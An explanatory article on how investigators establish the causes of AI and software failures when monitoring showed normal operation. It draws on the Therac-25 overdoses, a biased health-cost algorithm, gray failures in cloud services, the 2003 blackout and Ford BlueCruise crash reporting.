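# How investigators establish the causes of AI failures when monitoring showed normal operation

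## What a post-incident review does, and why a normal reading is not the end of it

A post-incident review examines an event in which a system hurt someone or nearly did. Reviewers collect records and testimony, establish what happened and in what order, look for causes, and recommend changes. Transport authorities, hospitals and software companies have long held such reviews under various names, and some now hold them on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The work is harder when the system's monitoring showed nothing wrong, or nothing serious, while people came to harm. Staff may well believe the monitoring at first, even when an injured person's account contradicts it.

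Hospital staff in Tyler, Texas, were in that position in 1986. Their machine contained no AI, but the case is unusually well documented and shows most of what a review has to do.

### The Therac-25 at Tyler

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled accelerator that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. The technical note *Turntable Positioning* explains that safe operation depended heavily on the turntable being in the right place. The older Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits to guard against a wrong setting, but the Therac-25 left that job largely to software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Leveson, a software-safety researcher, and Turner, an attorney, is the fullest account of the accidents that followed.

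On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center for an electron treatment of 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, so she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The screen marked the parameters "verified" and displayed "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. After a moment the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. The dose display showed 6 monitor units, the machine's count of radiation delivered, against the 202 she had requested, so the patient appeared to have received too little. The machine paused often, and no pause had ever caused more than inconvenience. She pressed "P" to proceed and got the same message and the same low reading.

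The patient, alone in a shielded room, had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second exposure hit him. The room's video monitor was unplugged that day and its audio monitor did not work, so the operator learned that something was wrong when the patient pounded on the door. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second on a spot about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later.

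Nobody in the building knew this at the time. The examining physician suspected an electric shock, the hospital physicist found the machine's calibration within specifications, and staff treated other patients with it for the rest of the day. AECL sent two engineers, who tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly explained that the machine could not overdose a patient. The company had poor reasons for this confidence. Its original safety analysis had left out the software, and after an earlier overdose at Hamilton it had modified the machine and claimed to have made it at least five orders of magnitude safer. A month before the Tyler accident, it had written to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that no malfunction could have caused a patient's burns there. The engineers at Tyler suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent engineering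 firm looked for one and found nothing, and the center put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, saw "beam ready", and got Malfunction 54 again. This man had a burn on the side of his face and died within three weeks.

The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and after much effort the two of them made the message appear again. The fault occurred only when the operator edited the prescription quickly, as practised operators do, and Hager needed practice before he could trigger it at will. He first measured a dose of about 804 rads, but then realised that the radiation had exceeded what his instrument could register. After adjustments, he measured more than 4,000. When an AECL engineer telephoned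 to say that he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him how fast to type. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

The fault was in the timing. After the operator entered a mode and moved to the bottom of the screen, the software spent about eight seconds setting a series of magnets, but it checked for edits only during the first step. If the operator went back, changed the mode and returned within those eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode and the turntable moved to match it, but the beam settings stayed set for X-rays. A high-current electron beam then reached the patient without the scanning that should have spread it out.

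### Why Leveson and Turner did not stop at the bug

Most earlier accounts named only that software error as the cause. Leveson and Turner considered this misleading and even dangerous. They argued that if a software error is the whole cause, the only ways to prevent a recurrence are to write perfect software or to use no software at all.

Their best evidence comes from the Therac-20, the older machine. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started to use it. He traced the trouble to odd editing sequences and to the same software error that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew some fuses. The designers of the Therac-25 had removed those circuits, which made the same error lethal.

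Another overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, supports the same conclusion. AECL had by then told users to disable the cursor-up key, but the new accident came from a different coding flaw. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. The console displayed only 7 rads, the total from two earlier exposures made to check his position. Leveson and Turner concluded that "there is always another software bug", and they listed four contributing factors rather than one cause: no procedure for following up reported incidents; overconfidence in the software, with the removal of hardware interlocks; "presumably" substandard software engineering; and unrealistic risk assessments.

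I say "presumably" because information about how AECL developed and managed its software remained partial. No authority ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson later pointed out in *Medical Devices*, so Leveson and Turner worked from regulators' documents, letters and lawsuit depositions. The comparison with the Therac-20 is better supported than anything they could establish about the company's internal practices.

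### The two questions, and the terms for answering them

At Tyler, investigators had to explain both what caused the harm and why the monitoring did not show it. The causes of the harm included the eight-second window and, further back, the missing interlocks and the unheeded reports. Leveson and Turner attributed the monitoring failure to the ion chambers, the detectors that measured the beam. The dose was too concentrated for them, so they saturated, as Hager's instrument did later, and gave a low reading. There was no independent check to compare that reading against.

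A review that establishes what caused a failure, but not why monitoring missed it, leaves the system open to another undetected failure. If AECL had only corrected the editing routine, the ion chambers would still have read low in the next beam of that strength, whatever produced it. The final repair plan therefore also included a hardware circuit, independent of the software, to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and meaningful messages to replace the cryptic malfunction codes.

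Investigators use *incident* to mean an event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it, though some definitions exclude near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now used for AI and shows that the public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act limits "serious incidents" to events in which harm has occurred. Borger's blown fuses would count only under the broader definition.

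A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. On the Therac-25 it was the mismatch between turntable and beam settings, which was harmless until someone pressed "B". An *indicator* is a measured quantity that operators use to judge how the system is doing, such as the 6 monitor units on the console. *Ground truth* is what actually happened, established from a source other than the system under review. At Tyler it came first from the patients' bodies and then from Hager's measurements. A *silent failure* causes harm without triggering any alert in the system's own monitoring. Tyler was not quite a silent failure, because the console displayed a malfunction code, but the code meant little to anyone at the hospital and the number beside it was misleading. Indicators can also mislead for other reasons, some of which involve no faulty sensor.

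A *contributing factor* is a condition that made an accident more likely or worse without being its main cause. A *probable cause* is an investigating body's formal statement of what most likely produced the accident. The phrase is best known from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the summary *NTSB Investigation Process*, the board determines the facts and circumstances, derives one or more probable causes from them, and issues recommendations to prevent a similar accident.

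### Prevention and liability

A safety investigation of this type aims to prevent future accidents, and aviation authorities keep it formally separate from lawsuits, which settle who is liable for past ones. The international rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, whose *Annex 13* (2024) makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Any judicial proceedings must run separately, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015). Similarly, the American regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties". The NTSB may invite a manufacturer to send technical staff to help, but it excludes anyone who is pursuing litigation or who represents claimants or insurers.

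Investigators who do not have to assign fault can list a confusing message or a broken intercom as a factor without first deciding whose duty it was to fix it. They can also name conditions that broke no rule. But reviews can still use evidence from lawsuits, and the Therac-25 record would be less complete without it. In one of the Tyler lawsuits, AECL's quality control manager testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem at two clinics in 1985 and believed it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether that problem was connected to the deaths.

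### What changes with a learned system

The investigators of the Therac-25 could eventually point to particular variables in a program and explain what each did. Investigators of a learned system have less to point to, because its developers do not write its rules. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody can look up the rule behind a particular answer in those numbers. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, lists three obstacles to understanding AI incidents. One is that causes are hard to infer from what an observer can see. The other two are that behaviour depends closely on the setting in which people use the system, and that things can go wrong at many points in its life, for example when developers update the data or retrain the model.

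Each of these makes it harder to do what Hager did. He could repeat a sequence of keystrokes on the same machine, running the same program, and get Malfunction 54 whenever he typed fast enough. Many generative systems, which produce text or images on request, choose partly at random among likely outputs. A reviewer who enters the same request twenty times may see the harmful answer once, or never, and has to estimate how often it appears. If the provider has replaced the model since the incident, the reviewer first has to find out which version the injured person was using.

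An AI service can also run normally and return a result without any error, even though the content is bad. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) call this "invalid inference" in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, and it was the main symptom in 14.5% of the high-severity incidents they examined. One of their examples of a working monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would miss a fluent false answer because the call that returned it counts as successful.

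AI differs from older technology only up to a point. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is so new that safety concepts must start afresh. They compare the Therac-25 with recent AI failures and find the same misplaced confidence, and they note that accidents can happen in either kind of system even when no single component has failed. The causes that Chen and colleagues found are also mostly familiar: infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' incorrect use (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%). In one example, a code defect suppressed an error during deployment, and an invalid model kept serving requests. Reviewers can inspect such code as well today as they could in 1986. However, the sample includes only incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis on file, so it probably leaves out many that engineers could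 not explain.

The same study gives a measure of how often monitoring misses problems that people notice. It compared hundreds of thousands of resolved or mitigated incidents in generative AI services with an equal number from other cloud services, all taken from Microsoft's internal incident database between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and automated monitors caught the rest. The monitors for generative AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%.

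Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to immaturity. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. If that explanation is right, the figure should fall with time, and it may have done so since early 2024. Invalid inference is harder to fix, because the methods for detecting it automatically were resource-intensive and not fully effective, and users were often the ones to report it. The 38.3% is also not a rate of missed harm. It comes from one company, it includes incidents reported by engineers as well as customers, and most of the serious incidents were slow service or failed deployments. It also excludes failures that neither a monitor nor a person reported, since those never entered the database.

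## How an indicator stays normal while harm accumulates

At Tyler, the console showed too low a dose because its detectors had saturated. An indicator can also stay normal when every sensor works, because people choose what it measures, which cases it counts and how soon it counts them, and those choices can miss harm. At least six mechanisms can keep a reading normal while harm grows. Each leaves different traces, so an investigator who suspects one knows which records to request.

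### A proxy in place of the quantity that matters

A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about, because it is easier to obtain. For example, a driver-monitoring camera in a car tracks where the driver's eyes and head point, because attention is hard to measure. Illness is hard to measure across millions of people, but their health care costs are already on file. Many American health systems therefore bought software that predicted costs and used the predictions to decide who needed extra care.

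Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used program of this kind. According to slides about the study in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the program reached 70 million patients a year in the United States. The health systems wanted to find people who were going to get sick and help them early. The program gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores went onto a fast track for help.

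The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, using information that the program was not trained to predict, such as active chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness. At any given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, whereas the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of need, and the program correctly predicted that it would go on spending less.

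According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Assuming a fixed number of places, this means the program was leaving out about six in ten of the Black patients who should have been included.

A dashboard that compared predicted costs with actual costs would not have shown the bias, because the program predicted costs accurately. Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers explicitly worried about bias but still did not notice that their choice of variable concealed it.

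An investigator looking for this type of failure needs the exact definition of what the developers trained the model to predict, and a second measure of the real concern from records that the monitoring never used. The second measure will also have flaws. People who see doctors less often probably receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions may understate how ill they are. In this case, that error would make the true gap larger than the measured one, which strengthens the finding.

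### An average that hides a group

Suppose that a system screens scans for a disease and misses 5% of the cases. After an update, the miss rate rises to 40% among patients scanned on one older machine, who make up 2% of the cases, and stays at 5% for everyone else. The overall miss rate is now

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%.

In 10,000 cases the system used to miss 500 and now misses 570. All 70 additional misses fall on a group of 200 patients.

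An alarm set to go off at a change of one percentage point would stay silent. If the hospital checks 1,000 cases a month, a more sensitive alarm would not help much, because chance alone typically moves the overall rate by about 0.7 points. The update could also have slightly improved the system for everyone else. If their miss rate fell from 5% to 4.3%, the overall rate would still be 5.0%, and no sample, however large, would reveal a change.

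Yet the problem is obvious in the same 1,000 cases to anyone who looks at the older machine's cases separately. About 20 of the cases come from that machine, and the system now misses eight of them, up from one.

Knowing which groups to separate is difficult. The type of scanner, for example, may not be among the model's inputs, and the logs may not record it. An investigator with no lead can try hundreds of groupings, but some will look bad by chance. An outside complaint about even a single patient can help by pointing to a clinic, a machine or a dialect before anyone has looked at the data. The investigator can then test that one grouping, and a high miss rate in it is much harder to dismiss as chance.

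### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Nobody can calculate a miss rate without knowing which answers were wrong. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) adopts two distinctions from an earlier survey: whether true outcomes arrive immediately or after a delay, and whether every case eventually gets one.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier for mental-health data whose performance degraded over time, with an alarm for any drop of more than 5% in precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are right). The alarm went off shortly after the decline began when outcomes arrived instantly, but it never went off during the simulation when they arrived a month or a year late.

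That result follows almost entirely from the set-up. The simulation lasted 20 steps and a one-month delay was 18 steps, so by the end the alarm had outcomes only for the first cases, which came before the decline. But a hospital that monitored one-year survival would have the same problem, because it could not use that outcome to detect in March what went wrong in January.

Until outcomes are known, organisations often rely on indicators that do not need them. Some of these compare current inputs with past ones. The usual measure in finance is the Population Stability Index, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold for a significant shift. Such a measure cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a local factory closes, next month's loan applicants may look the same on paper but be much less able to repay. In the mental-health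 simulation, a comparison across 22 input features produced scattered alerts even before anything had changed, and the alerts were unrelated to the size of the later decline.

Another kind of indicator estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 answers, the method assumes that about 90 are right. This works as long as the model's confidence matches how often it is right. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, that match breaks down, and according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* the estimates are typically too high. A reviewer who sees a steady "estimated accuracy" on a dashboard should therefore ask whether it was calculated from any real outcomes.

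Some hospitals can get substitute outcomes sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and software compares them with an imaging AI's predictions. Staff then inspect the cases that disagree. According to the review, the extracted diagnoses may also be wrong. The report is also not an independent check if the radiologist saw the AI's prediction before writing it.

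In other cases, the model's own decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcomes that would reveal its errors. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its model starts refusing reliable applicants from one town, the accuracy figures omit those mistakes, and the repayment rate among accepted applicants can stay the same or even improve.

For each case, an investigator can list when the system made its decision and when the outcome came in, if it did. The dates show the earliest point at which the monitoring could have registered the failure, and the gaps show which kinds of case have no outcomes. For those cases, the investigator has to rely on exceptions, such as loan applicants whom a loan officer accepted against the model's advice, or a random sample that the lender accepted as an audit.

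### A check that skips the part the user needs

Computers in a cloud service send "heartbeats", regular signals that they are still running. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes how the part of a program that answers requests can get stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working. The error-handling software then treats the program as healthy, even though a customer gets no answer.

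Huang and his co-authors, most of them at Microsoft, define *gray failure* as a state in which at least one user of a system, either a person or another program, observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer registers it as healthy. They call this disagreement *differential observability*.

One case comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost most of its network connection shortly after Azure moved it. A driver bug can cause such a fault. Azure's management software received the virtual machine's heartbeats (regular signals that it was running) through a local channel on the host computer, which did not depend on the broken connection. The software therefore kept recording the machine as healthy, except when the user rebooted it, and no repair began until a user reported the problem. Counters inside the virtual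 machine had shown the fall in traffic from the start, but the management software did not read them.

In another case, the automatic repair made matters worse. A storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug prevented that information from reaching the software that assigned data to servers. The software sent the server more data until it crashed and rebooted, then counted it as healthy and sent more. Eventually another check took the server out of service, which put more load on the remaining servers, and they began to fail in the same way.

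A small fault can also affect nearly every user. Large data centres route traffic through several core switches so that the others can take over if one crashes. A switch that only drops some packets at random does not count as crashed, and traffic keeps going through it. Suppose that there are *n* core switches and that answering one request means contacting *m* other servers. The probability that a request passes through the faulty switch at least once is

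1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

With four switches and 20 servers, this comes to 99.7%, so almost every request is at risk of delay even though three of the four switches work perfectly. Adding switches can make things worse, because each new switch might also develop such a fault.

Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They base this on their own experience with Azure and give no count, so the claim is better read as an informed opinion than a measured rate. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024) presented more Azure cases in a talk also called *Gray Failure*, which suggests that engineers had not solved the problem.

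An investigator will find the evidence on the user's side, in complaints, response times and error messages that the central monitoring never collected. It helps to put these on the same timeline as the monitor's readings. Gray failures, such as a slow memory leak, often begin with small faults that the system suppresses, then reach users, and trigger an alert only when the system goes down. The first alert is therefore a poor guide to when the incident began, and a review that counts harm only from that alert will undercount it.

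It can still be hard to tell which component was at fault. Huang and his co-authors recall teams at Azure blaming one another because nobody had clear evidence. They had more success after pooling reports from many machines. By mapping virtual-disk failures onto the network layout, they traced many of the failures to overloaded storage or to switches that had rebooted unexpectedly.

### An alarm that has stopped

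On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across eight American states and Canada and cut power to 50 million people (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). It involved no AI, but it shows in detail what can happen when an alarm fails and people take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The times below come from the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

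FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, used control-room software that alerted operators when a line went out of service or a voltage left its limits. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until it overflowed the program's memory buffers. FirstEnergy could have set up an alert for failures of the alarm system but had not. When no alarms came in, the operators assumed that nothing was wrong.

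At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. By 15:08 the staff had restarted the main server. Startup diagnostics confirmed that all the expected programs were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The diagnostics had the same weakness as Azure's heartbeats, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in. The computer staff first heard about the missing alarms from an operator at 15:42.

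By then FirstEnergy had lost three high-voltage lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying less than its rated load. The uncontrolled cascade began a few minutes after 16:00.

Much of the information the operators needed was available throughout. FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. At 14:32 one of these companies, American Electric Power, telephoned about a line that had briefly gone out of service. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. More calls followed, including some from a nuclear plant and from the regional coordinator. Control room charts driven by the failed servers kept scrolling but drew flat lines, because their pens repeated the last valid measurement, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed.

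The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, was also without its software for spotting dangerous conditions that afternoon, for unrelated reasons. An analyst had turned off the software's automatic trigger to fix a fault and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. After staff discovered this, a missing update about a line in another company's area kept the software from working until shortly before the cascade.

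A large power system normally produces a steady trickle of alarms, so a count of alarms per hour will show when they stopped. Charts that lose their usual small variations point to the same moment, and logs from neighbouring systems show what the alarms should have reported. Written notes need more caution. For example, one operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later.

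In the industry's own inquiry, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traced the causes to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is reasonable for deciding who has to change what, but an explanation of why the operators did not know must also include the stalled alarm program and the reboot that seemed to fix it.

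### A system that changes the outcomes it is scored on

Doctors use prediction models to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then affects whether the prediction comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way while its measured performance improves.

In one hypothetical case, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

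In a hypothetical example, the centre treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of these, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months, and the model learns to predict those figures. The centre then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their six-month survival falls to 30%.

A common score for such models is the *AUC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

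Before the change, 120 survivors and 80 deaths make 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,500 of these pairs (70 × 50) correctly, because the survivor comes from the first group and the patient who died comes from the second. In another 4,600 pairs, both patients come from the same group and tie, which counts as half correct. The AUC is therefore (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60. After the change there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, with 4,900 correct pairs and 4,200 ties out of 10,000, so the AUC is 0.70. In the appendix to their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues derive a shortcut for models with only two groups, where the AUC is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of survivors who come from the first group) and specificity (the share of deaths that come from the second).

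| | Everyone treated | Second group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first group, of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors in the second group, of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Deaths in both groups | 80 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Predicted survival, second group | 50% | 50% |
| Actual survival, second group | 50% | 30% |

The AUC rose even though twenty more people died. It measures only how well the model separates survivors from those who died, and withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups.

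The last two rows show a check that would have revealed the change. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival survive, and likewise for every other probability. After the change, 30 of the 100 patients in the second group survive, where the model predicted 50. Chance would typically move that number by about five, so a drop of 20 is very unlikely to be luck.

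The paper proves a general result about calibration. Take a model that was calibrated on the historical data. For each group of patients,

change in survival = change in treatment × effect of treatment.

In the example, treatment goes from 1 to 0 and its effect is 20 percentage points, so survival falls by 20 points. The model remains calibrated after deployment only if the change in treatment multiplied by its effect is zero for every group, meaning that each group's treatment either did not change or has no effect. A model that was calibrated before deployment and stays calibrated afterwards has therefore neither improved nor worsened outcomes through treatment decisions.

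Lost calibration is a sign of change, but an investigator cannot tell from it alone whether the change was for the worse. In the reverse of the example, the centre treated nobody in the second group until the model led it to start. Deaths fall from 100 to 80, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the model is no longer calibrated, since it predicts 30% survival for a group in which 50% now survive. Both indicators get worse because more patients in that group survive. A low AUC, such as outside researchers found for a widely used sepsis model, is therefore not proof of harm by itself. A hospital that withdrew its model on that evidence alone might be ending a policy that saved lives.

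Retraining a model, a routine repair, can also remove the warning sign. If the centre in the first example retrains its model on recent patients, the higher death rate becomes the baseline. The new version will predict 30% survival for the untreated group and be calibrated again, with an AUC of 0.70. A reviewer who checks only the latest version will find nothing wrong. To detect the harm, the reviewer also needs the original model and the data from before that model was deployed.

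No one knows how often any of this happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and simulated data, with no real patients. Their main results assume that there are two groups of patients, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under those assumptions, the problem can arise in ordinary conditions. If a treatment helps everyone to some degree and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC can only rise or stay the same, however well or badly the model performed beforehand. In some of the simulations, it rose by more than 0.1 while patients were being harmed. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which is misleading in these cases.

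Intensive care offers examples closer to practice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Stem-cell transplant recipients fall below this threshold, and more of them die without ECMO. The treatment may improve enough to save some of them, but nobody finds out because no one in the group receives it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support after a prediction of a poor outcome. These patients then die whether or not the prediction was right, so their deaths appear to confirm it.

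In such cases, accuracy figures are of little use to an investigator, and treatment records matter more. They show who received the treatment before and after the model was introduced, and the investigator can compare them with the deaths in each group. The most informative patients are those whose doctors continued to treat them despite a bad prediction. There are usually few of them, and their doctors probably had reasons to expect a better outcome, so their survival gives only a rough idea of what would have happened to the others if treated.

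## How the harm comes to light and who investigates

When no alert goes off, a review can start only after somebody notices the harm and tells a person who can act on it. At Tyler, a patient pounded on a door, and the hospital physicist investigated. Outside researchers found the bias in the cost-predicting program. In Ohio, neighbouring power companies telephoned with warnings. More recently, a Texas school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped school buses.

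Each of these observers sees only part of what happened. Victims know about the injury but may not know that software was involved. A patient whom the cost-predicting program passed over would have noticed only that nobody offered extra help. Frontline staff see many cases and can spot a pattern, unless they trust the machine more than the patient. Police attend a crash but often cannot read the car's records. Sidhu and colleagues add that the signs of an AI failure may be scattered among the developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build products on its model. They argue that when harm is spread thinly over many people, providers may be unable to detect it, and discovering it then depends on reports from the people affected.

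### Two fatal crashes that Ford did not know about

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

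NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford learned of two crashes. It found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored, and about the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked it for details. The police had already tried and failed to get information about the system.

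The car in Philadelphia had automatically called 911 through the driver's phone, but the crash data Ford received did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford also collected telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly to its maker, but these did not show whether an airbag had deployed.

### What the Standing General Order collects

Once Ford knew about the crashes, it had to report them. Since July 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, has collected such reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01. For partial automation like BlueCruise, known as Level 2, the NTSB describes the rule as follows. A manufacturer or operator must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these applies:

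- someone died;
- someone went to hospital;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing;
- the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

The 30-second window keeps a crash in the data even if the driver or the software switched the system off just before impact.

In 2024 companies had one day to report crashes involving a death, a hospital trip or a vulnerable road user, and five days to report other crashes covered by the order. Since NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025, they have had five days in every case. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eased some of the duties. Under both versions the clock starts when the company learns of the crash, so Ford could meet every deadline even if NHTSA didn't hear about a crash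 until weeks after it happened.

By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers had reported 99 and 60, eight others between 10 and 31, and nine fewer than 10.

These figures shouldn't be used to rank manufacturers by safety, because manufacturers may find out about different shares of their crashes. Suppose one manufacturer's cars have 1,000 qualifying crashes and it finds out about 3% of them, while another's have 100 and it finds out about 90%. The first reports 30 crashes and the second reports 90, so the first looks safer even though its cars had ten times as many crashes.

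The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of these crashes. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports, but the board's percentages imply a share of only about a quarter for all other manufacturers combined. Other manufacturers also had equipped cars. A study of nine large ones found the necessary features in more than half of their 2023 models.

Better detection cannot be the whole explanation, though. Even without telematics, Tesla would still have about 415 reports from other sources, over four times as many as the next manufacturer. Tesla may have more cars using the system, its drivers may use it for more miles, or its cars may crash more often per mile. The database does not record miles driven, so nobody can use it to separate these possibilities.

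Ford's own reports show how much a company without automatic detection relies on its customers.

| How Ford learned of the incident | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's social media search | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
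| Ford's own test operation | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |

Even the two telematics entries overstate what the technology found. One came from a test of a system still in development, and the description of the other shows that the driver had reported the crash. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the criteria.

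Outsiders see less of the crash data than NHTSA does. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, companies can claim confidentiality for the feature's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative, which is often what a researcher needs most. Consumer Reports raised this while supporting the reporting programme, which NHTSA has asked to continue for another three years.

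### From complaints to cases

A reviewer who has collected complaints has to decide which of them belong to the same problem. The usual tool is a written case definition, a method borrowed from the study of disease outbreaks. It specifies the system and versions, the dates, the kind of harm, and the evidence that must connect them. The criteria in the Standing General Order serve as a case definition. A case definition should leave out the suspected cause, because if a reviewer collects only crashes in which the driver was looking away, every case will seem to confirm that distraction was to blame.

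The reviewer then applies the definition to every report. At Ford, at least 92% of the initial leads come from the company that runs its insurance service program, and most have nothing to do with BlueCruise. Only about 8% to 14% of all leads need further investigation. The regulator may still interpret the definition differently. Ford submitted 35 reports, but NHTSA's website showed 31, probably because the agency decided that some did not qualify.

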